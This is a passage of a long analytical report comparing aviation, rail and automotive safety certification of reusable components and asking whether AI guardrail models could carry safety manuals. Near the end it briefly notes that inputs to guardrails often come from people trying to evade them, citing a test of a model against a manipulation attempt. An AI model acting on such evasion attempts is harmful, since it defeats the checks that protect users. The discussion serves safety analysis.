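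An integrator that breaks an assumption loses the credit for any objective that relies on it. If it switches to another compiler, it loses the credit in the second row, where the supplier's coverage results no longer count without fresh justification, but keeps the credit in the first row, which assumes nothing about the compiler. Listing assumptions separately for each objective therefore limits the effect of a mismatch, much as the weak contracts for the loader's arm did.

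For some objectives, the supplier typically gets no credit. One is that the compiled program is compatible with the aircraft's computer, including having enough time and memory. A data sheet in Rierson's course, from the operating-system supplier Green Hills Software, shows why. The company's operating system gives each program a partition, which is a protected share of the computer's memory and time. On a 200 MHz processor, switching partitions takes at most 1.1 microseconds, plus up to 3.9 microseconds of waiting for a call that the system can't interrupt, for a total of up to 5.0. A design with 1,000 switches a second would use up to 0.5% of the processor's time on switching. The figures would change on a different processor, so the integrator would have to measure them again.

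The data sheet also warns that some code the integrator adds, such as device drivers, has full privileges. A mistake in that code can overwrite any memory location, including one in a protected partition. The supplier's evidence can't rule this out, so the integrator has to develop that code carefully enough to protect everything else on the computer.

### Duties that continue after the sale

A supplier that follows the circular has to keep a list of every integrator and applicant that buys or uses the component, because a fault that appears in one aircraft may be present in all the others that use it. The maker of a freely downloadable AI guardrail would find it hard to keep such a list. Users report in-service problems to the supplier and to the FAA office that issued the letter, and all parties need an agreement on sharing this information. Before reusing the component, a new integrator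 has to check its service record for safety problems.

The supplier must also disclose its open problem reports, which describe known defects that it hasn't fixed. In Rierson's sample letter, the first integrator had found that none of these defects affected safety in its aircraft. Every later integrator has to review the reports again, because a defect that is harmless in one system may be dangerous in another. For example, an operating system might lose track of time after 100 hours without a restart. An airline that restarts its computers every night would never see this defect, but the operator of a long-endurance surveillance aircraft might.

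The records have to remain available after the supplier loses interest in the product or goes out of business, since somebody may still need them to keep aircraft safe. A supplier that doesn't want to hand over its source code can place it in escrow, where the FAA can still inspect it.

Changing the component has the most drastic effect, because the acceptance letter does not cover the new version. The parties have to analyse which requirements, code and tests the change affects, how it alters timing and memory use, and whether it could make any aircraft less safe. They then repeat the affected tests, and the FAA has to accept the new version as part of another project. The circular's examples of potentially harmful changes include one that leaves less than 5% of the memory or less than 10% of the available time unused. An integrator that changes the component without the supplier's help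 becomes responsible for meeting all the objectives that apply to the component.

A supplier therefore loses its acceptance letter if it makes even a small correction. Design & Reuse's *FAA Reaffirms Approval of LynuxWorks LynxOS-178 Reusable Software Components RTOS* reports a second acceptance for that operating-system family, covering version 2.2.2. The rule makes it clear which version the FAA accepted, but it probably also encourages suppliers to leave minor defects unfixed and list them as open problem reports.

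The FAA can also withdraw a letter. Its companion circular on shared aircraft computers, *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), gives several grounds, including that the component contributed to an accident or that its requirements turned out to be wrong or incomplete in a way that could reduce safety. Withdrawal stops new projects from using that version until somebody deals with the cause, but it doesn't affect aircraft already flying. If those aircraft need a repair, the FAA orders it through an airworthiness directive. Under the 2004 circular, a directive on any one system may end the component's reusable status everywhere.

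### Three safety cases on the railway

Rail divides the argument for safety into layers. EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling, distinguishes between generic and specific safety cases, and its new edition keeps that distinction. The main additions concern cybersecurity, software tools and safety tests. BSI published the new edition for Britain in May 2026 (*Railway Application*, 2026). Member countries have until May 31, 2027 to adopt it and until May 31, 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards.

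A guide to an earlier edition, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007), from the European committee that writes these standards, defines what each safety case covers:

- **Generic product:** a component that performs certain functions under stated conditions, whatever system it goes into.
- **Generic application:** a system for a whole category of uses, which engineers can configure for particular sites.
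- **Specific application:** one particular installation.

Each safety case comes with application conditions, which later users must satisfy for its argument to hold. They serve the same purpose as a car supplier's assumptions of use. An invented example shows how they pass from one case to the next.

The generic product is an axle counter, a trackside sensor that detects trains by counting their wheels. Its safety case has two conditions. The supply voltage must stay within 10% of its nominal value, and after a fault, staff may reset the counter only once someone has confirmed the track is empty.

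Another company uses the counter in a generic application, a controller for level crossings. The controller's built-in power supply meets the voltage condition. Its designers can't control what railway staff do, so they carry the reset condition forward into their own safety case. They also add a new condition that the counter must be far enough from the road to give 30 seconds' warning of a train at the line's top speed.

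The specific application is a crossing on a line with a limit of 120 km/h. A train at that speed covers 33.3 metres a second, so the counter must be at least 1,000 metres from the road. If a bridge forces the engineers to put it at 800 metres, the warning falls to 24 seconds and the condition fails. They can move the counter beyond the bridge, or the railway can lower the limit to 96 km/h. The reset condition goes into the operator's rule book, since only the operator's staff can fulfil it.

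Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) requires this accounting. Under its 2021 *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, an applicant must demonstrate that its safety case either fulfils each condition from the related cases or carries it forward, so a condition can be lost between companies only if someone breaks the rule. Safety manuals contain much the same information, but a car or factory integrator doesn't normally have to account for each condition to a regulator.

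The CRR also states that only the application-specific safety case can support placing a system in service, so neither the axle counter's safety case nor the controller's is enough to open the crossing. Applicants may refer to a generic case to avoid repeating work, and a company may prepare one for future projects.

Generic cases are more useful when a product crosses a border. The draft of the new edition, listed as CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), defines cross-acceptance as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. BSI's text limits the aim of cross-acceptance to generic products and applications. Under the 2007 guide, however, the customer and the supplier both evaluate the differences between the original use and the new one, and an assessor who knows the operating conditions examines those differences. The axle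 counter might need a new review of its performance in severe cold, for instance, but not of its whole design.

### Cost, speed and the first user's burden

When a supplier certifies a part against an assumed use, it pays for the assessment itself and can start selling as soon as the assessor has finished. If it guessed wrong about the market, it loses that money. In aviation, the supplier must also find a company with a real project, and that company shares the burden. Soon after the circular came out, Marty Gasiorowski of the avionics maker Honeywell told Aviation Today that the first applicant would inevitably have more work to do and would ask why it should pay for something that might help a competitor.

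The potential savings come with later approvals. Nick Bloom of Rockwell Collins, another avionics maker, said that getting reused software through a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification. Suppose, using roughly half for Bloom's estimate and inventing the other figures, that a first approval costs 100 units and each later one costs 50. Making the component formally reusable raises the first cost to 140 and cuts each later one to 20. This saves money only from the third product on, since two products cost 160 instead of 150, while three cost 180 instead of 200. The example fits what BAE Systems, a maker of flight controls, told the magazine. BAE had found that the new process would cost more than the old one for a single helicopter project. Its director of software engineering didn't want to be first, but said he wouldn't mind if he had four or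 five very similar applications.

The total saving also doesn't mean that every buyer saves. If three different companies buy the component, the first pays 40 units extra and the other two save 30 each. The first company has little reason to agree unless it expects to use the component again or the supplier compensates it.

Large components require substantial work. A manager at LynuxWorks, an operating-system supplier now called Lynx, estimated that one person could get through about 20 lines of code a day. Lynx gives the size of its system as about 60,000 lines, which would take one person 3,000 working days, or well over ten years. The company puts the full verification effort at tens of person-years and says that its accepted component has saved integrators six to nine months. DDC-I, a competing supplier, says in its *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026) that moving software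 to a new platform may require only reintegration and repeat testing if the operating system and programming interfaces stay the same. Both companies sell reusable operating systems, so these claims are probably generous, but it's easy to believe that skipping years of repeated checks saves a lot.

The first acceptance can be slow. LynuxWorks hoped to finish by August 2005, but the announcement of its letter came in March 2006 (Webster, 2006, *Market Wire*). A supplier following the assumed-use route might have been selling a certified part during those months, but its customers would have had only a certificate for an untried use.

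Assumed-use certification therefore looks better for parts with many buyers and moderate risks, such as car microcontrollers, where waiting for a first vehicle would delay every buyer. The aviation rule makes more sense when there are few buyers, each project already has a regulator, and an overlooked assumption could bring down an aircraft. Rail falls between the two, because a supplier can complete a generic safety case before it has a site, but no railway can rely on that case alone.

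### What a supplier without a first customer can do

A supplier can do much of the work before it has a customer. It can develop the component to the required level, draft the credit table, analyse how the component might harm the surrounding system and prepare a data sheet. Green Hills said it had designed its software for this kind of reuse from the start. It hadn't yet obtained a letter under the circular, but it had delivered certification records to customers 15 times under the ordinary process, in which the integrator submits the records as part of its own project. The supplier earns revenue this way, but each new FAA office may ask to see everything again.

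Another option is to find a partner that will benefit from later uses. LynuxWorks worked with Rockwell Collins on the displays of a business jet, and Collins expected to use the same operating system in the flight management system of a Chinese regional jet. Collins also had approval records for an almost identical system and let LynuxWorks use them as a guide. A supplier could also attract a first customer by offering a lower price or a share of later sales.

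A public program can also provide the first use. The first component to receive a letter was a small voice-compression program for radios, made by DVSI. It began in prototype radios for an FAA communications program, and Collins then put it into a radio that the FAA certified on a Boeing 737. The FAA had an interest in the result because every radio of that type would have needed the same compression method.

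If several customers are interested but none wants to go first, the 2004 circular lets the supplier write one reuse plan that covers several projects, as long as all the users have the same version of the component. For operating systems and general-purpose computing modules that don't depend on the aircraft, the FAA's 2013 text also lets the agency issue a letter before the later stages of integration are complete. There must still be an actual certification project, so a supplier can't apply with only a hypothetical aircraft.

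The supplier should plan for reuse before the first sale, whichever route it chooses. David Hempe, the FAA manager responsible for the area, told Aviation Today that the agency didn't intend to issue letters retroactively for software that had only met DO-178B. A company that gets its first product approved in the ordinary way may have to write down years of unstated assumptions before anyone can formally reuse its software.

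## The view that only whole systems can be called safe

Aviation and rail regulators won't approve a part for use on its own, but they still give it credit that later projects can use. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distrusts even that credit. In *The Therac-25* (2017), she writes that "software by itself isn't safe or unsafe" and that nobody can judge a program's safety by looking at the program alone. She says some government standards contain the belief that reused software is safer than new software, and she sees no justification for it.

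### Accidents in which nothing failed

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, starts from the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements for a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes were still reliable, because their requirements didn't include stopping a car in that distance.

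Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and the movement produced stray electrical signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and making either part more reliable wouldn't have prevented it.

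Safety requirements can also conflict in ways that only the designer of the whole system can settle. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. A supplier of door controllers can build in both behaviors, but which one should take priority in a smoky tunnel depends on the railway.

Some certifiers also hold this view. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies industrial equipment, argues in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that safety is not a property of components, because it arises from how they interact.

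Leveson also says that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. If that's right, most of the checks in the standards address the smaller problem, because they mainly establish that the software meets its requirements. She gives no count, though, so the size of the difference is unclear. The Mars case is less damaging to component certification than it looks, because the noise was expected and somebody could have written in the manual for the legs that they may falsely signal a touchdown while unfolding.

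### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software from the Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 had two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one in reserve. Part of the software aligned the unit on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped at the last moment, the crew could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

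The failure then went as follows:

1. The alignment program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The reserve unit stopped first, and the active one followed in less than a tenth of a second.
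4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters broke off and the self-destruct system fired.

No Ariane 4 flight could reach such a value, so the software's clean record on those flights was no better evidence of its safety on Ariane 5 than the temperature program's record in dairies was of its safety in the brewery.

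The unstated assumption was that horizontal speed would stay within Ariane 4's range for as long as the alignment program ran. Engineers had come close to noticing it. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin. The source code did not mention this reasoning, and the volume of project documents hid it from outside reviewers.

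The Board wants every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, as a safety manual would provide, and says that one for this unit would have helped to reveal the mismatch. The claim about this unit is mostly convincing, because the ceiling of 32,767 follows from the code and the supplier could have stated it without knowing anything about the next rocket. But the Board also found that the designers never fully worked out what values the variable could take after lift-off, so they might have written "large margin" in the manual and left out the number. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so an integrator reading the manual would have had to find the flight data and compare it with the limit.

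The Board's account of the testing supports Leveson more strongly. The project originally planned to include the real guidance units in its simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 it decided to simulate the units instead, partly because they already counted as fully qualified on their own. The Board accepted the project's other reasons, such as the precision of the test signals, as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for this rocket. When investigators later ran the software with the real trajectory, they reproduced the failure exactly, so testing the real units in the simulations could have saved the rocket.

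### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The machine treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current, because equipment in the beam's path absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position, the patient received far too much radiation.

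An earlier model, the Therac-20, could work without its computer, which was added only for convenience. Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if the setup was wrong. AECL reused software routines from the Therac-20 and the even older Therac-6 in the Therac-25, but replaced some of the hardware protection with software checks.

On March 21, 1986, an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. The software paused several times in that time, but because of a coding error, it checked for changes only during the first pause. It missed her correction, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray settings.

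The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was much too low. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, the unit of radiation dose then in use. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, concentrated on a spot about a centimeter across. He died five months after the treatment. On April 11 the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

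The Therac-20 at a teaching center in Chicago blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. The center's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the same software error. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

The reused software therefore depended on other equipment to stop the beam if the settings and the turntable disagreed. No manual could have listed the coding error, because nobody had found it, but a manual could have stated this dependence, just as STMicroelectronics tells integrators to add an external watchdog. A careful integrator who read even one such line would probably have noticed that the interlocks were missing.

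AECL was not a careful integrator. Its developers wrote very little documentation, and its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason. In November 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL in writing for an independent check on the turntable's position. AECL still hadn't fitted one when the Tyler patients were treated. A manual would have given AECL one more written warning, but there is little reason to think the company would have acted on it.

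Neither accident is a pure case of parts meeting their specifications, because both involved mistakes in software that had done no harm in an earlier model.

### The same argument about AI models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar case about AI in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, people can't meaningfully ask an AI safety question without specifying a context.

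Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails. They conclude that "we cannot delegate safety questions to models", especially questions about misuse, and that most defenses belong elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

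A moderation model has the same problem if it reads only the text. An email scanner is also a reusable component, but Narayanan and Kapoor trust it more because it can inspect the link and the attachment. Their argument is therefore mostly about how much a component can inspect, and it doesn't rule out third-party safety components.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context, so models should refuse to produce it. They originally made another exception for intimate images made without consent, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model can't know whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that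 tradeoff worthwhile, though blocking all emails would not be.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the newsletter *Jural Networks*, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the surrounding system or the way people deploy it. He thinks choosing well takes skill and finds blanket statements that exclude either option unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning and testing models is still useful. O'Keefe is right that some of the work should happen on the model, but a useful change to a model doesn't make it safe in every product, so his reply does little to answer the objection to certificates.

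*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), a paper from the University of York, is more directly about components. It uses "upstream" for safety work on a general model before anyone has chosen an application, such as testing whether the model will explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety is traditional engineering, which examines a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

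McDermid and colleagues doubt that the car industry's "safety element out of context" is as practical as it sounds. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, one on the rear axle only, or one at each rear wheel only. If a motor on one rear wheel stops, the car may pull to the side, whereas if a single motor on the axle stops, both rear wheels just lose drive. The supplier therefore has to analyse every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues found harder than analysing one real car. A moderation model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its supplier probably can't analyse them all.

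McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the two kinds of work by turning upstream findings into questions for the product team. For example, models often do worse on data unlike their training data. A team taking a self-driving car from France to Germany could therefore ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar-looking signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can read them. McDermid and colleagues also sketch a safety case with separate layers for the general model, the model adapted to a purpose, and the whole system, similar to the generic and specific cases used in rail. They describe the link between the layers as a research problem, so a product team can't assume that a good upstream test result gives it the information it needs.

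The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* argues for the systems view with the example of an app that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside is, the worst it can do is give the wrong answer, and the post credits this to the engineer who restricted the output. But the example also supports certifying components, because anyone can check that a component outputs only those two answers before knowing which app it will go into.

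### A guardrail that works and still does harm

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for students and buys a moderation model to screen their messages. The model's content policy covers self-harm. A student writes that she has been cutting herself and doesn't know whom to tell, and the model correctly flags the message. The company's software then blocks it and displays a standard notice that the message broke the rules. The chatbot would have given her a helpline number, but it never receives the message.

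Nothing malfunctions in this invented case. The guardrail detected what its policy specifies, which would count as a success on a benchmark, and the software blocked the flagged message, as its programmers intended. The student is still worse off than she would have been with no guardrail, because the filter came before the only part of the product that could have helped her. Lowering the guardrail's miss rate would produce more cases like hers.

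A supplier could address this particular problem by stating in a safety manual that a self-harm flag may mean the writer needs help, and that the integrator must provide a suitable response instead of only a refusal. The condition is easy to write once somebody has thought of the student, but a supplier that expected the guardrail to screen comments on a news site is less likely to think of it.

### Whether a conditional claim survives

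The accidents do refute the claim "this part is safe". The same coding error blew fuses in Chicago and killed patients in Texas, so safety can't have been a property of the code.

But a sensible certificate makes a narrower claim, that the part behaves in a stated way under stated conditions. In the form that Šljivo and colleagues use for their lifting-arm software, the Ariane unit might have had this contract:

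- **Assumption:** the number related to horizontal speed never exceeds 32,767 while the alignment program is running.
- **Guarantee:** converting that number does not shut the unit down.

The contract is true on both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, but its assumption fails on Ariane 5, so the integrator has to change something before launch. Leveson's argument gives no reason to doubt such a claim.

She even praises a program that depends on such claims. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, requires safety decisions to be based only on facts that people can verify by observation, measurement or test. Leveson reports that the Navy had lost no submarine in the program in the 54 years since it began, after losing about one every three years before that. Test results for a valve or a filter can be such facts, but they become misleading when somebody treats them as a judgment of the whole submarine's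 safety.

A comment on the Alignment Forum essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The commenter says the car is equally safe whether or not a standard for the rod exists, but that it would be foolish to rely on the rod without one. A certificate can therefore be worth having solely because it changes what the buyer knows.

Leveson could reply that people don't read certificates so carefully. She warns that companies may limit their safety efforts once they have followed a standard, because they feel they have done their duty. The Ariane project's 1992 decision illustrates this danger. This is a serious objection to how people use certificates, and better wording would only partly address it. A rule that no certificate may replace a test of the finished product would do more.

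### Interactions that nobody listed

Conditions that nobody thinks to write down are a harder problem. A product with 10 components has 45 pairs that might interact, and one with 20 has 190, before counting groups of three or more.

Suppose the student chatbot's owner changes the software so that messages about self-harm do reach the chatbot, which replies with a helpline number. The company also uses an output guardrail that masks phone numbers to protect privacy, so the student receives a kind message with the number blacked out. Both parts again meet their specifications. The privacy guardrail's manual probably states that it masks phone numbers, but its supplier would have had no reason to mention helplines.

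Two components can also share weaknesses that testing either one alone won't reveal. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so one may be a poor check on the other. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 1 conversation out of 100 and a guardrail misses 10% of harmful answers. If the guardrail's misses are unrelated to the chatbot's mistakes, a harmful answer gets through in 1 conversation out of 1,000. If the guardrail shares the chatbot's weaknesses and misses half of this chatbot's harmful answers, the figure is 1 in 200. The supplier's 10% was a fair result on its own test data, but the integrator can discover the 50% only by testing the two models together.

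Engineers have methods for finding such interactions before an accident. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design with a list of prompts and asks what would happen if each one came true. Four of the prompts that McDermid and colleagues mention would suit the student chatbot:

- **Omission:** the guardrail returns no verdict because its service is down. Does the message go through or disappear?
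- **Commission:** it flags a history essay about a massacre. Can the student appeal?
- **Too much:** it masks the helpline's number along with private ones.
- **Other than:** it returns the verdict for somebody else's message.

The team could have used the third prompt to catch the blacked-out number, but only if it had access to the whole product. A supplier working alone could ask the same questions but would have to guess most of the answers.

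Testing the whole product can also reveal faults that nobody suspected. A full simulation of Ariane 5 could have exposed the guidance fault even if no engineer had worried about the variable involved. The Board recommended both making the implicit assumptions in the flight software explicit and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible.

Whole-system testing isn't sufficient either, as the Therac-25 shows. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL tested the software mostly as part of the complete machine and did little testing of it alone. Its manager cited 2,700 hours of use, and the machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident there. None of this revealed an error that appeared only when a practised operator corrected a setting within eight seconds. A careful review of the code on its own would have had a better chance,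 because the mistake was in a few lines that a reviewer could read without the machine.

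## The case for giving guardrails a safety manual

A supplier may be able to show, for instance, that its guardrail flags 94% of threatening messages that are in English and under a certain length, though no supplier can show that its guardrail will make an unknown product safe. Chip makers sell processors on similarly limited claims, and such claims suit guardrails better than they suit most AI components.

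One reason to give guardrails a safety manual is that their function is narrow. A guardrail receives one item and returns a category, a score, or a yes or no, whereas nobody can list everything a general chatbot should do. An assessor can therefore run thousands of items through a guardrail and count the errors without having the product it will be used in. A moderation model has too many possible uses for its supplier to analyse each one, but so does a general-purpose microcontroller, and STMicroelectronics handled that problem by limiting its safety claim with assumptions of use.

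The better reason is that many product makers can't assess a guardrail themselves. Classifiers that detect child sexual abuse images are the extreme case. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so the maker of a photo-sharing app can't lawfully put together a test set. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained and tested its new classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. An app maker has no such partnership and must rely on what the supplier publishes.

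Ordinary guardrails raise a milder version of the problem. A tester who sees no misses needs about 150 disallowed items to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 2%. A small homework app that receives 10 such messages a month would need 15 months to collect them, and somebody would have to read all its messages to find them. A supplier with hundreds of customers can do this work once.

Even with a manual, the integrator still has some work to do. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) advise safety teams to ask how accurate a model is on their own policy. They recall that in 1996 people in Scunthorpe, England, couldn't sign up for the internet service AOL because its profanity filter blocked four letters inside the town's name. A manual could have stated that the filter also matched letters inside longer words.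 An integrator with British customers could then have tested it on a list of place names.

### Who argues for parts of the idea

Kim and colleagues make the engineering argument about robots that run on large AI models. They want guardrails that engineers can verify and update separately, that work in combination, and that the robot can't bypass. They also want each module to have an explicit interface and its own responsibilities.

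Their main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A guardrail with a fixed rule about hot objects near children might reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. In their design, the monitoring module instead passes on a keep-out zone around the child, with a radius of 1.0 metre rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The module that controls movement then slows the robot and steers it around the zone. The example suggests that a manual should describe the exact form of a guardrail's output and what the receiving software must do with it, since an output of only "unsafe" can leave the product in a worse state.

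Two of Kim and colleagues' conditions would make natural assumptions of use. One is that every plan and command passes through the guardrail before the robot moves, which an engineer can check on a diagram. The other is that the guardrail shares no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and shares as little training data as possible. They admit that integrators may find this hard to ensure, because models from different companies often learn from the same data. They call for ways to measure the overlap. Without such a measure, an integrator can't really confirm the assumption.

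They also warn that false alarms add up when every module applies its strictest setting. If three guardrails each flag 2% of harmless items, and their mistakes are unrelated, the product stops 5.9% of harmless items. The integrator might then have an unusable robot even though each supplier's figure is correct.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes that developers turn each safety claim about a component into a record that software can read, with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. One sample record gives an image classifier's accuracy as 85% under a specified attack, and its context field lists the model's architecture, the dataset and a software version. The evidence field includes a hash, a short code computed from the model's file, which no longer matches the file if anyone changes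 it. An automated check can then block a release whose records don't meet the product's requirements.

For a guardrail, the context field could contain conditions such as "English only", which the integrator's tools would compare with the product's settings. This would work well for a downloadable model. But a customer of a hosted service never receives the model file, so it can't compute its hash and has to trust the supplier about which version is running.

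Zhao also proposes rules for combining claims. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, one cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Zhao allows for other rules, and guardrails would need them. Suppose one guardrail catches 80% of disallowed items and another catches 60%. If the product blocks whatever either of them flags, it catches at least 80%. If it blocks only what both flag, it may catch as little as 40%, because the 20% that one misses and the 40% that the other misses may not overlap. A combined score of 60% would understate what the first product catches and could overstate what the second catches, and only the integrator knows how the guardrails are connected.

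Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates for AI safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They warn that a product's owner can't freeze the configuration it has checked if another company may update the model inside it. Pakzad (2026) argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that guardrails need as much scrutiny as the models they protect, including tests for particular languages and settings.

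None of these works proposes the full regime of a safety manual, independent assessment and checks by the integrator. Kim and colleagues even say that safety is a property of the whole system. The case for extending the regime to guardrails is based on an analogy with cars and factories rather than on evidence that it has worked for guardrail suppliers.

### What guardrail suppliers already document

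Suppliers already publish part of what a safety manual would contain. The table compares three recent guardrails on ten points, drawn mainly from IEC 61508's provisions for software manuals. It uses the documents an integrator would probably open first. For gpt-oss-safeguard, these are OpenAI's announcement and its technical report on both sizes of the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). For Granite Guardian, they are IBM's usage page, whose code examples are for version 3.3, and *Granite Guardian 4.1* from Ollama, a company that distributes open-weight models. For Shieldstral, the source is Mistral's announcement. "Not given" means only that these documents don't contain the item.

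| Item | OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard | IBM: Granite Guardian | Mistral: Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Label text under a policy that the developer writes | Judge prompts, answers, retrieved documents and function calls | Answer a yes-or-no question about text, images or both |
| Excluded use | Chatting with end users (not recommended) | Anything except the prescribed yes-or-no scoring | Not given |
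| Languages | 14 tested, but in chat and not in classification | English only | Wider coverage still in development |
| Input length | Not given | Not given | No limit given; long documents still in development |
| Threshold | Returns a conclusion with reasoning | Returns yes or no | Score from 0 to 1; the integrator chooses the threshold |
| Known failures | May do worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples; its reasoning may contain invented content | Attacks may produce unsafe outputs | Not given |
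| Timeout or error | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Outside measures | OpenAI describes using faster classifiers to select what the model checks | Test any custom criteria | Not given |
| Version | Research preview, October 2025, two sizes | 4.1, April 2026 | August 2026 release |
| Problem reports | Feedback through a community run by the non-profit ROOST | Not given | Not given |

The three suppliers describe the purpose of their models quite well but give much less help with failures, and none tells the integrator what to do when no verdict arrives. In IBM's sample code, the function that reads the model's answer returns an empty score if it finds no verdict. An application that blocks only on "yes" would then let the unchecked item through. A car maker would expect a safety manual to cover this case, as ST's does for a processor that stops responding.

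Thresholds can be unclear too. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* describes risk scores from 0 to 0.3 as low, 0.4 to 0.7 as medium and 0.8 to 1.0 as high. A score of 0.35 or 0.75 falls in no band. The writer was probably thinking in steps of 0.1, but a programmer still has to decide what the product does with a score of 0.75.

Some of the published evidence is for a use that the supplier advises against. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages by having it answer exam questions, which OpenAI says does not directly measure classification. An integrator who sees Swahili in the list could easily miss that. OpenAI also considers resistance to manipulation less important for these models because end users shouldn't be talking to them. This reasoning seems weak, since the text that a guardrail classifies often comes from people who want to get past it. In one of OpenAI's chat tests, a user's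 message tried to trick the model into producing a forbidden phrase, and the smaller model scored only 0.512 out of 1 for resisting. The result may not carry over to classification, but a manual should have an entry on attacks aimed at the guardrail.

Version numbers matter because a newer model may not be better at the integrator's particular task. According to Ollama, Granite Guardian 4.1 is better than version 3.3 at detecting faulty function calls, but its score for detecting harmful content fell from 0.81 to 0.79. A company that uses it only to filter harmful messages has little reason to upgrade.

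IBM has published usage advice since at least *Granite Guardian* (2024), an early paper on the model family that has a section on deployment guidelines and limitations. The closest thing to a safety manual may be OpenAI's (2026) card for its child-safety classifier, which has sections on intended uses, integration into a child safety system and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the developers of competing classifiers publish no such cards, partly because they fear criticism or liability.

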